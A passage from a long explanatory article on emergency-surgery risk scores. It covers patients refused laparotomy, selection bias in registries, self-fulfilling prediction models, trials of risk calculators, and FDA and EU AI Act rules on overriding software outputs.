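| Disease that surgeons couldn't operate on | 11.9% |
| Patient declined surgery | 10.2% |

The score only partly accounts for some of these reasons. When surgery could not treat the disease, an operation could hardly have lowered the risk of death, whatever risk the score predicted.

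For surgery to have made no difference to the death rate, the patients' true risk of death with surgery would have to be about 80%, rather than the 41% the score predicted. By a rough calculation, the score would have to be missing factors that multiply the odds of death by nearly six. Frailty alone probably can't account for that. The British studies cited by Evans and colleagues found that frail patients died about three times as often as patients in general, and the score already captures part of that difference through age and ASA class. Frailty, advanced cancer and inoperable disease together might account for it.

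Once a team has decided not to operate and believes that the patient is dying, it may focus on comfort and stop treatments that might prolong life. Palliative care staff saw 62.6% of the patients who died in hospital. The 80.2% death rate may therefore be higher than it would have been if these patients had received the fullest treatment short of surgery.

The audit may also have missed survivors. Only about half of the hospitals that send NELA data on operations contributed to it. Staff can find patients who had surgery in the operating theatre's records, but no such list exists for patients who didn't. Staff are probably more likely to remember a patient who died of a perforated bowel than one who recovered on antibiotics.

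Surgery would probably have saved some of these patients, but almost certainly far fewer than 360, and the audit data don't show which ones. They also don't show that the patients wanted to risk surgery. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026), one in five of the decisions involved neither the patient nor the next of kin. In 42.6% of cases, the audit recorded only one specialty as involved, nearly always general surgery.

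The table lists a high NELA score among the recorded reasons for turning down about half of the patients in the audit, but the score was built from patients surgeons accepted. If the patients turned down were more fragile than accepted patients with the same data, their true risk was higher than the score suggested. The team may then have been right to refuse surgery even though the score it relied on was too low. Because these patients never enter the data on operations, developers of a later version can't use that data to find out whether the score underestimated their risk.

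Selection can also hide the effect of a real risk factor. NELA reports that death rates among NoLap patients were similar at every level of frailty. A fit patient whom surgeons refuse to operate on probably has something else badly wrong, such as septic shock or widespread cancer. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a parallel in heart patients, among whom obese people seem to live longer because patients who develop heart disease without being obese tend to have some other, more dangerous cause. Another possible explanation for the NELA finding is that an untreated perforation kills fit and frail people at similar rates.

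### How many patients are missing, and how many of them live

Counting these patients is a recent idea. McIlveen, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *A prospective cohort study characterising patients declined emergency laparotomy*, followed every adult whose condition called for an emergency laparotomy at one Scottish district hospital over 14 months. They also checked theatre logbooks and lists of emergency scans for patients the surgical teams might not have recorded. Of 314 patients, 100 had no operation, and 37 of those were still alive a month later. The teams gave poor fitness as the reason for 74 of the 100 and advanced cancer for six. Four patients had declined surgery, and the notes contained no reason for the other 16.

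McIlveen and colleagues estimated how many patients would have died with surgery. They used P-POSSUM and a general survival model that starts from a person's normal life expectancy and accounts for the added danger of the emergency.

| | Had surgery (214) | No surgery (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within a month | 27 | 63 |
| Deaths P-POSSUM predicted with surgery | 37 | 40 |
| Deaths the general model predicted with surgery | 26 | 30 |

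The models were reasonably accurate for the patients who had surgery, and P-POSSUM overestimated their deaths, so a simple tendency to underestimate deaths can't explain the gap among those who didn't have surgery. But a model can be accurate for accepted patients and still fail for refused ones, as in the worked example. McIlveen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some patients may have preferred symptom relief to an operation and intensive care. They conclude only that surgery might have prolonged some lives.

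The way the decisions were made is more troubling. A consultant, the most senior grade of doctor, was involved in 66% of decisions not to operate, compared with 83% of decisions to operate. Teams also took less time on average to decide against surgery than to decide for it, and were less likely to use a CT scan or a formal risk assessment. A quick decision may be kind and correct when a patient is plainly dying, but the median life expectancy of the refused patients before the emergency was about four years, and for a few it was more than 30.

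*Characterisation of older patients that require, but do not undergo, emergency laparotomy* (Price and colleagues, 2024) describes 750 NoLap patients aged 65 or over at 64 British centres in 2021. Half were over 83 and 70% were frail. Within 90 days, 79% had died. Of the fifth who survived, 77% went home but needed more care than before. The 90-day death rate in NELA's audit was higher, at 86.7%, probably because that audit included only patients with a perforation or failing blood supply, while 17% of the patients in Price and colleagues' study had a blocked small bowel.

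The definition of a missing patient matters even more in *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies* (Darbyshire, Kostakis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched a Portsmouth hospital's electronic records for diagnoses that can require emergency bowel surgery and found 3,997 patients, of whom 1,748 (43.7%) had no operation. Only 22.4% of these unoperated patients died within 30 days, because the search also picked up people who recovered with fluids and antibiotics and may never have needed surgery. Among the unoperated patients with worrying vital signs on arrival, 50.3% died.

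At the other extreme, McIlveen and colleagues cite an audit in Perth, Australia, in which only 13 of 211 eligible patients (6%) had no operation. The smaller this share, the less selection can distort a score. If surgeons in the worked example had turned down only six of the 40 frail patients, the death rate in the registry would have been 48%, close to the true 50%, rather than the 37% recorded when they turn down 30. A hospital that operates on nearly everyone therefore gives a more accurate estimate of how the next patient would fare with surgery, even if some of its patients would have been better off without surgery.

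The international guidelines *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* (Peden, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) recommend that databases include patients who were eligible for surgery, did not have it "and died". Taken literally, this wording would leave out the patients who survived without surgery, and the registry would make it look as if every eligible patient who did not have an operation died.

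### Operations that could not have helped

Surgeons can also make the opposite mistake of operating on someone surgery can't save. Javanmard-Emamghissi, Doleman and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative futility in emergency laparotomy*, asked 451 clinicians how soon after an operation a patient would have to die for it to count as futile. About half chose 72 hours. The team therefore looked for deaths within three days of surgery in NELA's records from December 2013 to December 2020 and found 7,442 among 180,987 patients, or 4%.

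In 673 of those 7,442 patients (9%), the surgeon opened the abdomen and found disease that surgery could not treat. Surgeons found the same in 541 (0.3%) of the patients who lived longer than three days. So 45% of all patients with such disease survived the first three days after the operation. For them, the operation may have settled the diagnosis and given them and their families time to prepare.

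For the other 91%, an early death doesn't prove that operating was a mistake. Half of the patients who died within three days had a NELA score of 32.4% or less, which means their predicted chance of surviving the month was at least two in three. Some patients with those odds will die early even if every decision to operate was sound. A failing blood supply to the bowel was a reason for surgery in 30% of the early deaths, compared with 7% of the other operations. But about 85% of the patients who had surgery for it lived beyond three days.

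Refusing surgery to everyone with a score above 50% wouldn't have prevented many of these deaths, because only about a quarter of the patients who died within three days scored that high. It would also have denied surgery to many patients who survived. In *Beyond high-risk*, which covers much the same years of the audit, about 36% of the patients with a score of 50% or more were alive 90 days after surgery. That is roughly 1,850 people, most of whom would probably have died without an operation.

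Scores designed to predict death within 30 days may be unsuitable for identifying patients who will die very soon after surgery. Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Early Postoperative Death in Patients Undergoing Emergency High-Risk Surgery*, studied 13,953 emergency laparotomies in the south of England and concluded that the usual tools predict early deaths poorly. More than a third of the patients who died in hospital did so within three days.

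Javanmard-Emamghissi and colleagues take the 4% as a reassuring sign that British surgeons choose their patients well. The figure only weakly supports that view, because surgeons who refused far too many patients would also have few early deaths. An earlier review by several of the same researchers, *The false dichotomy of surgical futility in the emergency laparotomy setting* (2022), found three studies of futile emergency laparotomy, all limited to patients who had surgery, and argued that research on futility must also count those who didn't. In one of the three, which used the American NSQIP registry, the share of surgical patients with a predicted risk above 75% fell from 2.4% to 1.5% over nine years. If surgeons have become more selective, registries now hold fewer of the patients whose risk scores are least certain.

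### When a refusal seems to prove the score right

When a high risk score persuades a surgeon not to operate and the patient dies, the death can seem to confirm the score, just as it can seem to confirm a surgeon's own pessimism. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove mathematically that a prediction model can harm patients in this way while appearing to work well.

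They give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those predicted by a model to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and without it these patients die even sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model ranks patients at least as well as before.

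A hypothetical surgical example works the same way. A score correctly puts the risk of death with surgery at 20% for 100 patients and 60% for another 100. Without surgery, 95 of the second 100 would die. The hospital stops operating on anyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

| | Everyone has surgery | No surgery above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients with a 20% score | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths among patients with a 60% score | 60 | 95 |
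| All deaths | 80 | 115 |
| C-statistic of the score | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Under the new rule, 35 more people die, and the score's c-statistic rises from 0.71 to 0.88. Checking calibration would reveal a problem, since 115 patients died and the score predicted 80 deaths. But the hospital might conclude that the score had underestimated the risk. If it recalibrated the score using these deaths, the predicted risk for the second group would rise from 60% to 95%, and the refusals would look even more justified.

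A surgical registry wouldn't give even that warning, because it would include only the 100 patients who had surgery. The score predicted 20 deaths among them, and 20 occurred. The registry would omit the 35 extra deaths.

Refusing surgery isn't always harmful. If 95 of the second 100 would also have died with surgery, the rule would have caused no additional deaths and spared those patients an operation. There would be 95 deaths after refusal whether or not surgery could have prevented any of them, so deaths after refusals can't show whether the refusals were right. That depends on what would have happened with surgery, which nobody can observe once the surgeon has refused.

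The formal proof covers a much simpler situation than an emergency department. Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that doctors treated either everyone or no one before they had the model, that patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature, and that doctors then follow a strict cut-off. But surgeons have always chosen which patients to operate on, and most refusals in the NoLap audit had several reasons. The proof shows that a score can have a good c-statistic and still cause harm. It doesn't estimate how often scores cause harm in surgery, and no study seems to have measured that.

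A helpful score can look worse for similar reasons. If critical care saves many patients with high scores, the c-statistic may fall, and someone who judged the score only by its accuracy might withdraw it.

Low scores can also be misleading. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, apparently because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low. Similarly, a surgical patient's predicted risk of 4% may be low partly because similar patients received critical care, so a hospital shouldn't assume the risk would stay at 4% on an ordinary ward.

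Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. In emergency surgery, such a trial would have to follow everyone who might need an operation. If it counted only deaths after surgery, clinicians could improve their results by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

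### Counting patients who have no operation

American registries have begun to include patients treated without surgery, whom the NSQIP registry traditionally left out. *Expanding the scope of quality measurement in surgery to include nonoperative care* (Wandling, Ko and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2015 pilot at 13 hospitals in the United States and Canada that recorded every kind of treatment for appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder or a blocked small bowel.

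Of the 2,091 patients, 573 (27.4%) had no operation, and they accounted for 21 of the 31 deaths. Nineteen of those 21 patients had a blocked small bowel. Surgeons avoided operating on 69.9% of patients with this condition, a higher share than for any other. Among patients with a blockage, 4.5% of those who had no surgery died, compared with 3.3% of those who had it. These rates are weak evidence of which treatment was better, because 13.7% of the unoperated patients had widespread cancer, compared with 8.2% of those who had surgery. When Wandling and colleagues added the unoperated patients to their comparison of hospitals, 12 of the 13 hospitals changed rank.

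The trial run became a permanent part of the registry. In 2024 the American College of Surgeons released preliminary figures for emergency patients treated with and without surgery, but did not adjust them for how ill the patients were. The College's *ACS Releases First-Ever Risk-Adjusted Report for Improving Emergency General Surgery* (2026) announced the first report to adjust for this. That report covers more than 32,000 operative and non-operative cases at 86 hospitals between July 2024 and June 2025. Patients who did not have surgery are followed for 30 days from the surgeon's consultation, because they have no operation date to count from.

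This is an advance for hospitals that want to judge their emergency care as a whole, but it doesn't yet help a surgeon treating an individual patient. The report compares hospitals, and only the 86 participating hospitals can see it. That is about a tenth of the number that supply data for the ACS calculator.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that patients and doctors should ideally have two forecasts, one of the patient's risk with the treatment and one of the risk without it, an approach they call "prediction under interventions". For the woman with the blocked bowel, these would be her risk of death if she has surgery tonight and her risk if the team waits. The second forecast requires a registry that includes unoperated patients, but such a registry is not enough. Waiting will look safer than it is if surgeons wait mostly with patients who are mildly ill, and more dangerous than it is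 if they mostly refuse to operate on patients who are already dying.

Statisticians can correct for such differences only if the records show why each surgeon operated or held back. The records would need to include reasons such as frailty, unexplained tenderness and the patient's wishes, written down before anyone knows the outcome. In the Scottish study, McIlveen and colleagues found that most teams that cited poor fitness hadn't explained in the notes what they meant.

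## Whether the score changes what surgeons do

A surgeon can believe that a patient has a 40% risk of dying after surgery and still be right to operate. Suppose that of 100 patients with a perforated bowel, 40 would die with surgery and 90 without it. Operating on all of them would save 50 lives. A good risk score would predict the 40 deaths, but the decision also depends on how many patients would die without surgery. The ACS calculator, SORT, POTTER and the NELA score don't estimate that.

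The woman with the blocked bowel is a harder case because the surgeon doesn't know whether part of her bowel is dead. Suppose the surgeon estimates a 30% chance that it is, and the risks of death are as follows.

| | If the bowel is alive (70%) | If the bowel is dead (30%) | Overall risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate tonight | 5% | 40% | 15.5% |
| Don't operate | 2% | 95% | 29.9% |

Operating roughly halves her risk. It would still be safer if her risk with surgery were the calculator's 4% or the surgeon's original 20%, because both are well below the 29.9% risk without it. Overriding the score would change what the surgeon tells her family, and perhaps where she goes after the operation, but not the decision to operate.

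The chance of dead bowel matters much more. With these figures, surgery is safer whenever that chance is above about 5%. The team could also wait a few hours and operate if she got worse. If waiting this way lowered her risk of death if she has dead bowel from 95% to 55%, operating tonight would be safer only when the chance of dead bowel was above about 17%. On survival alone, a more accurate estimate of the risk of death after surgery can change the decision only when the risks of operating and not operating are fairly close.

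### The trial by Sacks and colleagues

In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks, Dawes and colleagues tested whether seeing a calculated risk changes surgeons' decisions. They gave a national sample of American surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. They randomly assigned 384 surgeons to receive only the cases and 395 to also receive a risk calculator's estimates. The surgeons estimated the chance of serious complications or death, and the chance of recovery, with and without an operation. They then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend operating.

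The table shows the average risk that surgeons gave for operating, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Case | Calculator's estimate | Surgeons without the calculator | Surgeons with the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing blood supply to the bowel | 25% | 64.6% (23.2) | 43.7% (20.2) |
| Bleeding in the gut | 38% | 53.4% (24.1) | 47.7% (17.4) |
| Blocked small bowel | 14% | 17.5% (14.9) | 13.6% (10.6) |
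| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% (21.8) | 13.4% (15.2) |

Surgeons who saw the calculator's estimates estimated lower risks in all four cases than surgeons who didn't, and they disagreed less with one another. For the failing blood supply and for appendicitis, their average estimate was a little over halfway from the other group's to the calculator's. But they were no more willing to operate. Both groups rated their willingness at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

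Sacks and colleagues call the lower estimates more accurate, but the cases had no real outcomes, so "more accurate" can only mean closer to the calculator's estimates. The calculator's estimate may have been too low in the case of the failing blood supply. The 2013 ACS model underestimated deaths among patients whose colon had too little blood supply, and a small American study found that the calculator underestimated serious complications after emergency laparotomy. If the true risk in this case was 55%, the two groups of surgeons were about equally wrong.

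It is surprising that willingness to operate did not change, because surgeons' views of risk seem connected with their decisions. *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), a companion study by the same group, examined how surgeons' answers to the four cases were related. Surgeons who thought it very risky not to operate were 32.7 percentage points more likely to operate than those who thought it fairly safe. The equivalent difference for the expected benefit of surgery was 18.7 points. Together, perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in decisions.

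One likely explanation is that the calculator gave no estimate of the risk of not operating, so surgeons had no reason to revise their own estimate of that risk. Another is that some surgeons decide first and estimate the risks afterwards. A surgeon who feels sure that a patient needs an operation may then rate the operation as safer and waiting as more dangerous. Correcting that surgeon's estimate of operative risk wouldn't change the decision, because the surgeon didn't base the decision on it.

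An experiment with urologists had the same result. According to UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior*, showing surgeons the risk in numbers and pictures made their estimates more alike but barely changed their recommendations. The follow-up study, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, examined gist, a surgeon's overall impression of an operation, such as "dangerous but worth it." A surgeon could lower a risk estimate from 65% to 44% and still have that impression.

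These experiments recorded what surgeons said they would do for patients described on paper, and real decisions may differ. In NELA's NoLap audit, for instance, teams listed a high NELA score among their reasons for about half of the decisions not to operate, although some may have cited it to support a choice they had already made. Scores may also have more influence on decisions that neither experiment tested, such as whether to book a critical care bed.

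### Trials with real patients

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) describes the Perioperative ORACLE trial, which used real patients but tested anaesthesia staff instead of surgeons. The 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists worked remotely, reading the electronic records of 5,071 adults having surgery. They predicted which patients would die within 30 days and which would develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within seven days. For a randomly selected group of patients, they also saw a machine-learning model's predictions.

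The researchers used weighted kappa to measure how closely the clinicians agreed with the model. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Without the model's predictions | With the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| C-statistic for death | 0.780 | 0.793 |
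| C-statistic for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 |

The clinicians took notice of the model, but their predictions of death hardly improved. They already agreed with it fairly well when they couldn't see it, so they may have learned little from seeing it. Surgeons shown POTTER's predictions for written cases did improve at predicting death.

The trial's conclusion that the model didn't help is too firm. Only 98 patients died, and the true effect on the c-statistic for death could plausibly range from a loss of 0.070 to a gain of 0.097. That range includes a gain of 0.05, the average advantage that scores had over surgeons in the review by Yang and colleagues. The model may well have helped predict kidney injury, which 450 patients developed. The c-statistic gain there was 0.046, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

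ORACLE was part of a larger trial called TECTONICS, according to Washington University's *Perioperative Outcome Risk Assessment with Computer Learning Enhancement*. TECTONICS measured patients' outcomes. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 35,302 patients to have a remote team available to advise the anaesthesia staff during their operation, and 36,625 to usual care. The remote team reviewed cases and responded to alerts about patients' vital signs.

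The support made no measurable difference. In both groups, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days and 3.2% had respiratory failure. Rates of kidney injury and delirium were almost the same.

This trial is only indirect evidence about risk scores, because the advice came after the decision to operate. The remote team also reviewed only a third of the patients assigned to it, and sent alerts for about 6%. If reviews prevented one in five deaths among the patients reviewed, and those patients were at average risk, deaths in the whole group would fall by about 7%. The trial couldn't have distinguished that from no effect, since its results are compatible with anything from 13% fewer deaths to 16% more.

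A planned trial comes closer to testing whether a prediction changes an individual patient's care. *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) After Surgery* describes a three-arm trial of machine-learning advice built into clinicians' normal work at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers will record whether staff follow recommended steps, such as avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys, and how many patients have kidney injury, need dialysis or die in hospital. Measuring the steps is useful because a trial that records only deaths can't show whether clinicians ignored the advice or followed it without effect.

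Emergency surgery needs the same kind of trial, in which one group of surgeons sees the score and another does not. The trial would have to follow everyone who might need an operation and record whether each patient had one, who performed it and where the patient went afterwards.

### Why scores go unused

In SNAP-2, most teams used no formal risk tool, which means many surgeons have no score to disagree with. Inconvenience is part of the reason. *Eye of the beholder*, a study of surgical trainees, found that they underused risk calculators, partly because the tools were poorly integrated with electronic records and with the way trainees work. Their ratings of how easy the calculators were to use varied widely, and no calculator was rated best overall. The paper suggests letting clinicians customise the tools, because their preferences were unpredictable.

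The ACS calculator is hard to make more convenient because the American College of Surgeons' terms of use forbid building it into a hospital's record system or automating it in any way. The record system may open the calculator in a new browser window, but someone still has to type in the procedure code and 20 patient characteristics, many of which the hospital's computer already holds.

The College has a reasonable case for keeping control, because a hospital that built its own copy could go on using old weights for years. NELA warned of a similar problem when it updated its score in 2020. A live connection to the College's version would avoid this, but the terms don't allow that either. The restriction isn't technically necessary, since SURPAS, another calculator built from NSQIP data, can put its inputs and results into the patient's medical record and print a chart for the patient to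 keep.

Typing in the woman's details is a bigger obstacle at night, when the junior doctor who would do it may also be arranging her scan, taking blood and answering calls from the wards. Even a five-minute task can seem pointless to a team that has already decided to operate. POTTER would reduce the typing, because it has only 4 to 11 questions, but it wouldn't give the team more reason to want the score.

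Surgeons may also distrust the scores, sometimes with good reason. The scores leave out facts that surgeons can see, and some predict too many deaths because their weights are outdated. A surgeon who has repeatedly seen P-POSSUM overestimate the risk may reasonably stop looking at it, but may also conclude that scores in general are wrong and ignore a better calibrated one.

Fear of blame could discourage surgeons from calculating a risk, because others could quote the number if the patient dies. The family may ask why the surgeon operated if the risk was 40%, or what went wrong if it was 4%. It is unclear how common this motive is, and a written estimate could equally protect a surgeon by showing that the family knew the danger.

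Published results give surgeons a more calculable reason to worry. Suppose ten patients each have a calculated risk of 10%, but frailty that the score misses raises their true risk to 30%. If a surgeon operates on all ten, about three will die, though the score predicted one death. The surgeon may have been right to operate and may have warned every family that the risk was 30%. If the published comparison uses only the calculated risk, those warnings are left out, and the surgeon's observed-to-expected ratio for these patients is about 3. Refusing such patients is safest for the surgeon's reputation, even if surgery is their best chance.

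### What American rules ask for

American rules, through Medicare's quality measure 358, encourage surgeons to calculate risk, but only before planned operations. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #358*, a surgeon must document the patient's own risk from a calculator built on data from several institutions, the calculator's name, and a discussion of that risk with the patient or family.

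The measure has a separate code for excluding emergencies. Its list of eligible operations includes dividing adhesions and removing part of the small bowel, the two operations the woman might need. Her surgeon would get credit for calculating and discussing the risk if the operation were planned, but gets none because it is an emergency. The exclusion spares teams from paperwork when there is little time, but many emergency patients wait hours for an operation, and their risks are usually much higher than those of patients having planned surgery.

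The measure also neither restricts overriding the score nor requires surgeons to record or explain a disagreement with it. A surgeon who calculates a 4% risk and tells the patient that figure has met the measure, whether they add that the real risk is probably 20% or keep that belief to themselves. A surgeon who gives a careful, accurate estimate of 20% without using the calculator has not met it.

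The FDA, which regulates the software, is concerned that doctors will trust a program too much. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), legally nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets this.

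In the FDA's view, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the user probably won't have time to review the reasoning. The agency also says time pressure worsens automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. Software that fails the criterion counts as a medical device, and the FDA may require the maker to submit it for review before selling it.

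Two examples in the guidance show roughly where the FDA draws the line. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it to plan ahead and discuss the options with the patient. It does intend to regulate software meant to guide immediate action by predicting death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements.

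A calculator for emergency surgery falls between the two. POTTER predicts death within 30 days from facts the surgeon enters once, which resembles the transplant example, but surgeons would use it for a decision they have to make that night. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Whether to operate on a patient who is bleeding to death surely counts, but the same decision for a woman with a blocked bowel who could wait until morning may not, even though surgeons could use the same app for both patients.

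The guidance also recommends that software describe its method in plain language, show how the method applied to the individual patient, and point out missing information. The ACS calculator usually defaults to "No" for unknown items, which fits poorly with that last recommendation. Marking these items as unknown would give surgeons a specific reason to doubt the figure, which is more useful than a general warning that the calculator leaves things out.

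### The European rule on disregarding an output

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and must help those people stay aware of automation bias. The article protects a surgeon's ability to depart from the score but doesn't specify when the surgeon should.

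This requirement doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical devices are in the later group. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the political agreement behind the new law kept them in the high-risk category.

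The rules would apply to a surgical calculator only if it counted as AI and as a medical device, and only if it were the kind of device that an outside body must assess. The ACS calculator's gradient boosting and POTTER's trees were both learned from data by a computer, so they probably count as AI. SORT is a short formula with fixed weights, and its status is much less certain. The College also says its estimates are for information only and don't replace a doctor's advice, which might support an argument that its calculator isn't a medical device. The Act doesn't apply in England and Wales, where surgeons use the NELA score most.

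The EU may remove the requirement for medical devices before it takes effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed reforming the medical device laws. Under that proposal, AI devices would still fall under the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later.

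The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so they also have a commercial interest. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote later in December.

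Losing Article 14 would probably make little difference to surgeons, because they can ignore a percentage on a web page with or without it. Article 14 matters more for software that acts on its own prediction, for instance by assigning a patient with a low score to an ordinary ward.

Both the FDA and the AI Act guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer too readily. The ORACLE trial suggests this concern is reasonable, since clinicians moved towards the model's predictions without clearly becoming more accurate. But the surgeons in the trial by Sacks and colleagues didn't change their decisions. If surgeons are more likely to ignore an accurate score than to follow an inaccurate one, rules against automation bias address the smaller of the two problems.

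### Whether surgeons should write down their reasons

A hospital could require surgeons to write down a reason whenever they override a score. The best argument for this is that it would produce evidence about which reasons are good ones in an emergency. Nobody knows this now, because few surgeons record both their estimate and their reason before operating.

A national audit such as NELA, which covers about 23,560 patients a year, could collect that evidence quickly. If the surgeon's estimate and the score differed by a factor of two or more in 38% of them, as in the study of heart valve patients, surgeons would write about 8,950 reasons a year, or about one a week at each of the roughly 180 hospitals taking part. If those patients died at the audit's average rate of 8.1%, about 725 would die each year. That should be enough to compare common reasons, such as frailty and suspected dead bowel,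 and to see whether surgeons are more often right when they estimate a higher risk than the score or a lower one.

Writing down a reason may also improve the decision. Surgeons in the PARTNER trials seem to have judged risk better when they could name a specific obstacle. A surgeon who has to explain why they think the risk is higher may notice that the calculator already includes that reason. The note would also help the doctor who takes over in the morning. Unexplained mentions of poor fitness were common in the Scottish study, and the next doctor can't tell from such a note whether the problem is permanent or might improve with treatment.

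The main argument against the requirement is that it makes agreeing with the score easier than disagreeing. A tired surgeon can accept a calculated risk of 4% with no further work or write a paragraph to change it to 20%, and some would accept the 4%. Grove and Meehl, who wanted a high threshold for overriding, would approve if the requirement mainly discouraged weak overrides. But it might discourage good overrides just as much, particularly when the surgeon's reason is an impression that is hard to put into words.

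Surgeons could also avoid the requirement without changing their minds. Where the score is optional, they could skip it, leaving nothing to override. They could change an input, such as entering a higher ASA class, until the calculator gives the figure they expected. Or they could write "clinical judgment" every time. Changing an input does the most damage because it hides the disagreement and puts a false entry in the record. If that entry goes into a registry, it also affects the next version of the score.

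If lawyers or managers use the notes mainly to find fault, surgeons will write them defensively, and the reasons they record will stop being useful as data. But it would be hard to justify keeping the notes from a patient's family when those notes explain why the surgeon thought the patient was in more danger than the calculator showed.

A lighter requirement would avoid most of these problems. Every surgeon would record an estimate before seeing the score, so that agreeing would take as much work as disagreeing. Surgeons would give a reason only if their estimate differed greatly from the score, and they could choose it from a short list with room for a few words. If the patient couldn't safely wait, the surgeon could say both aloud for a colleague to write down before the operation started. The audit would publish which kinds of reason turned out to be right, without ranking surgeons by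 how often they disagreed with the score.
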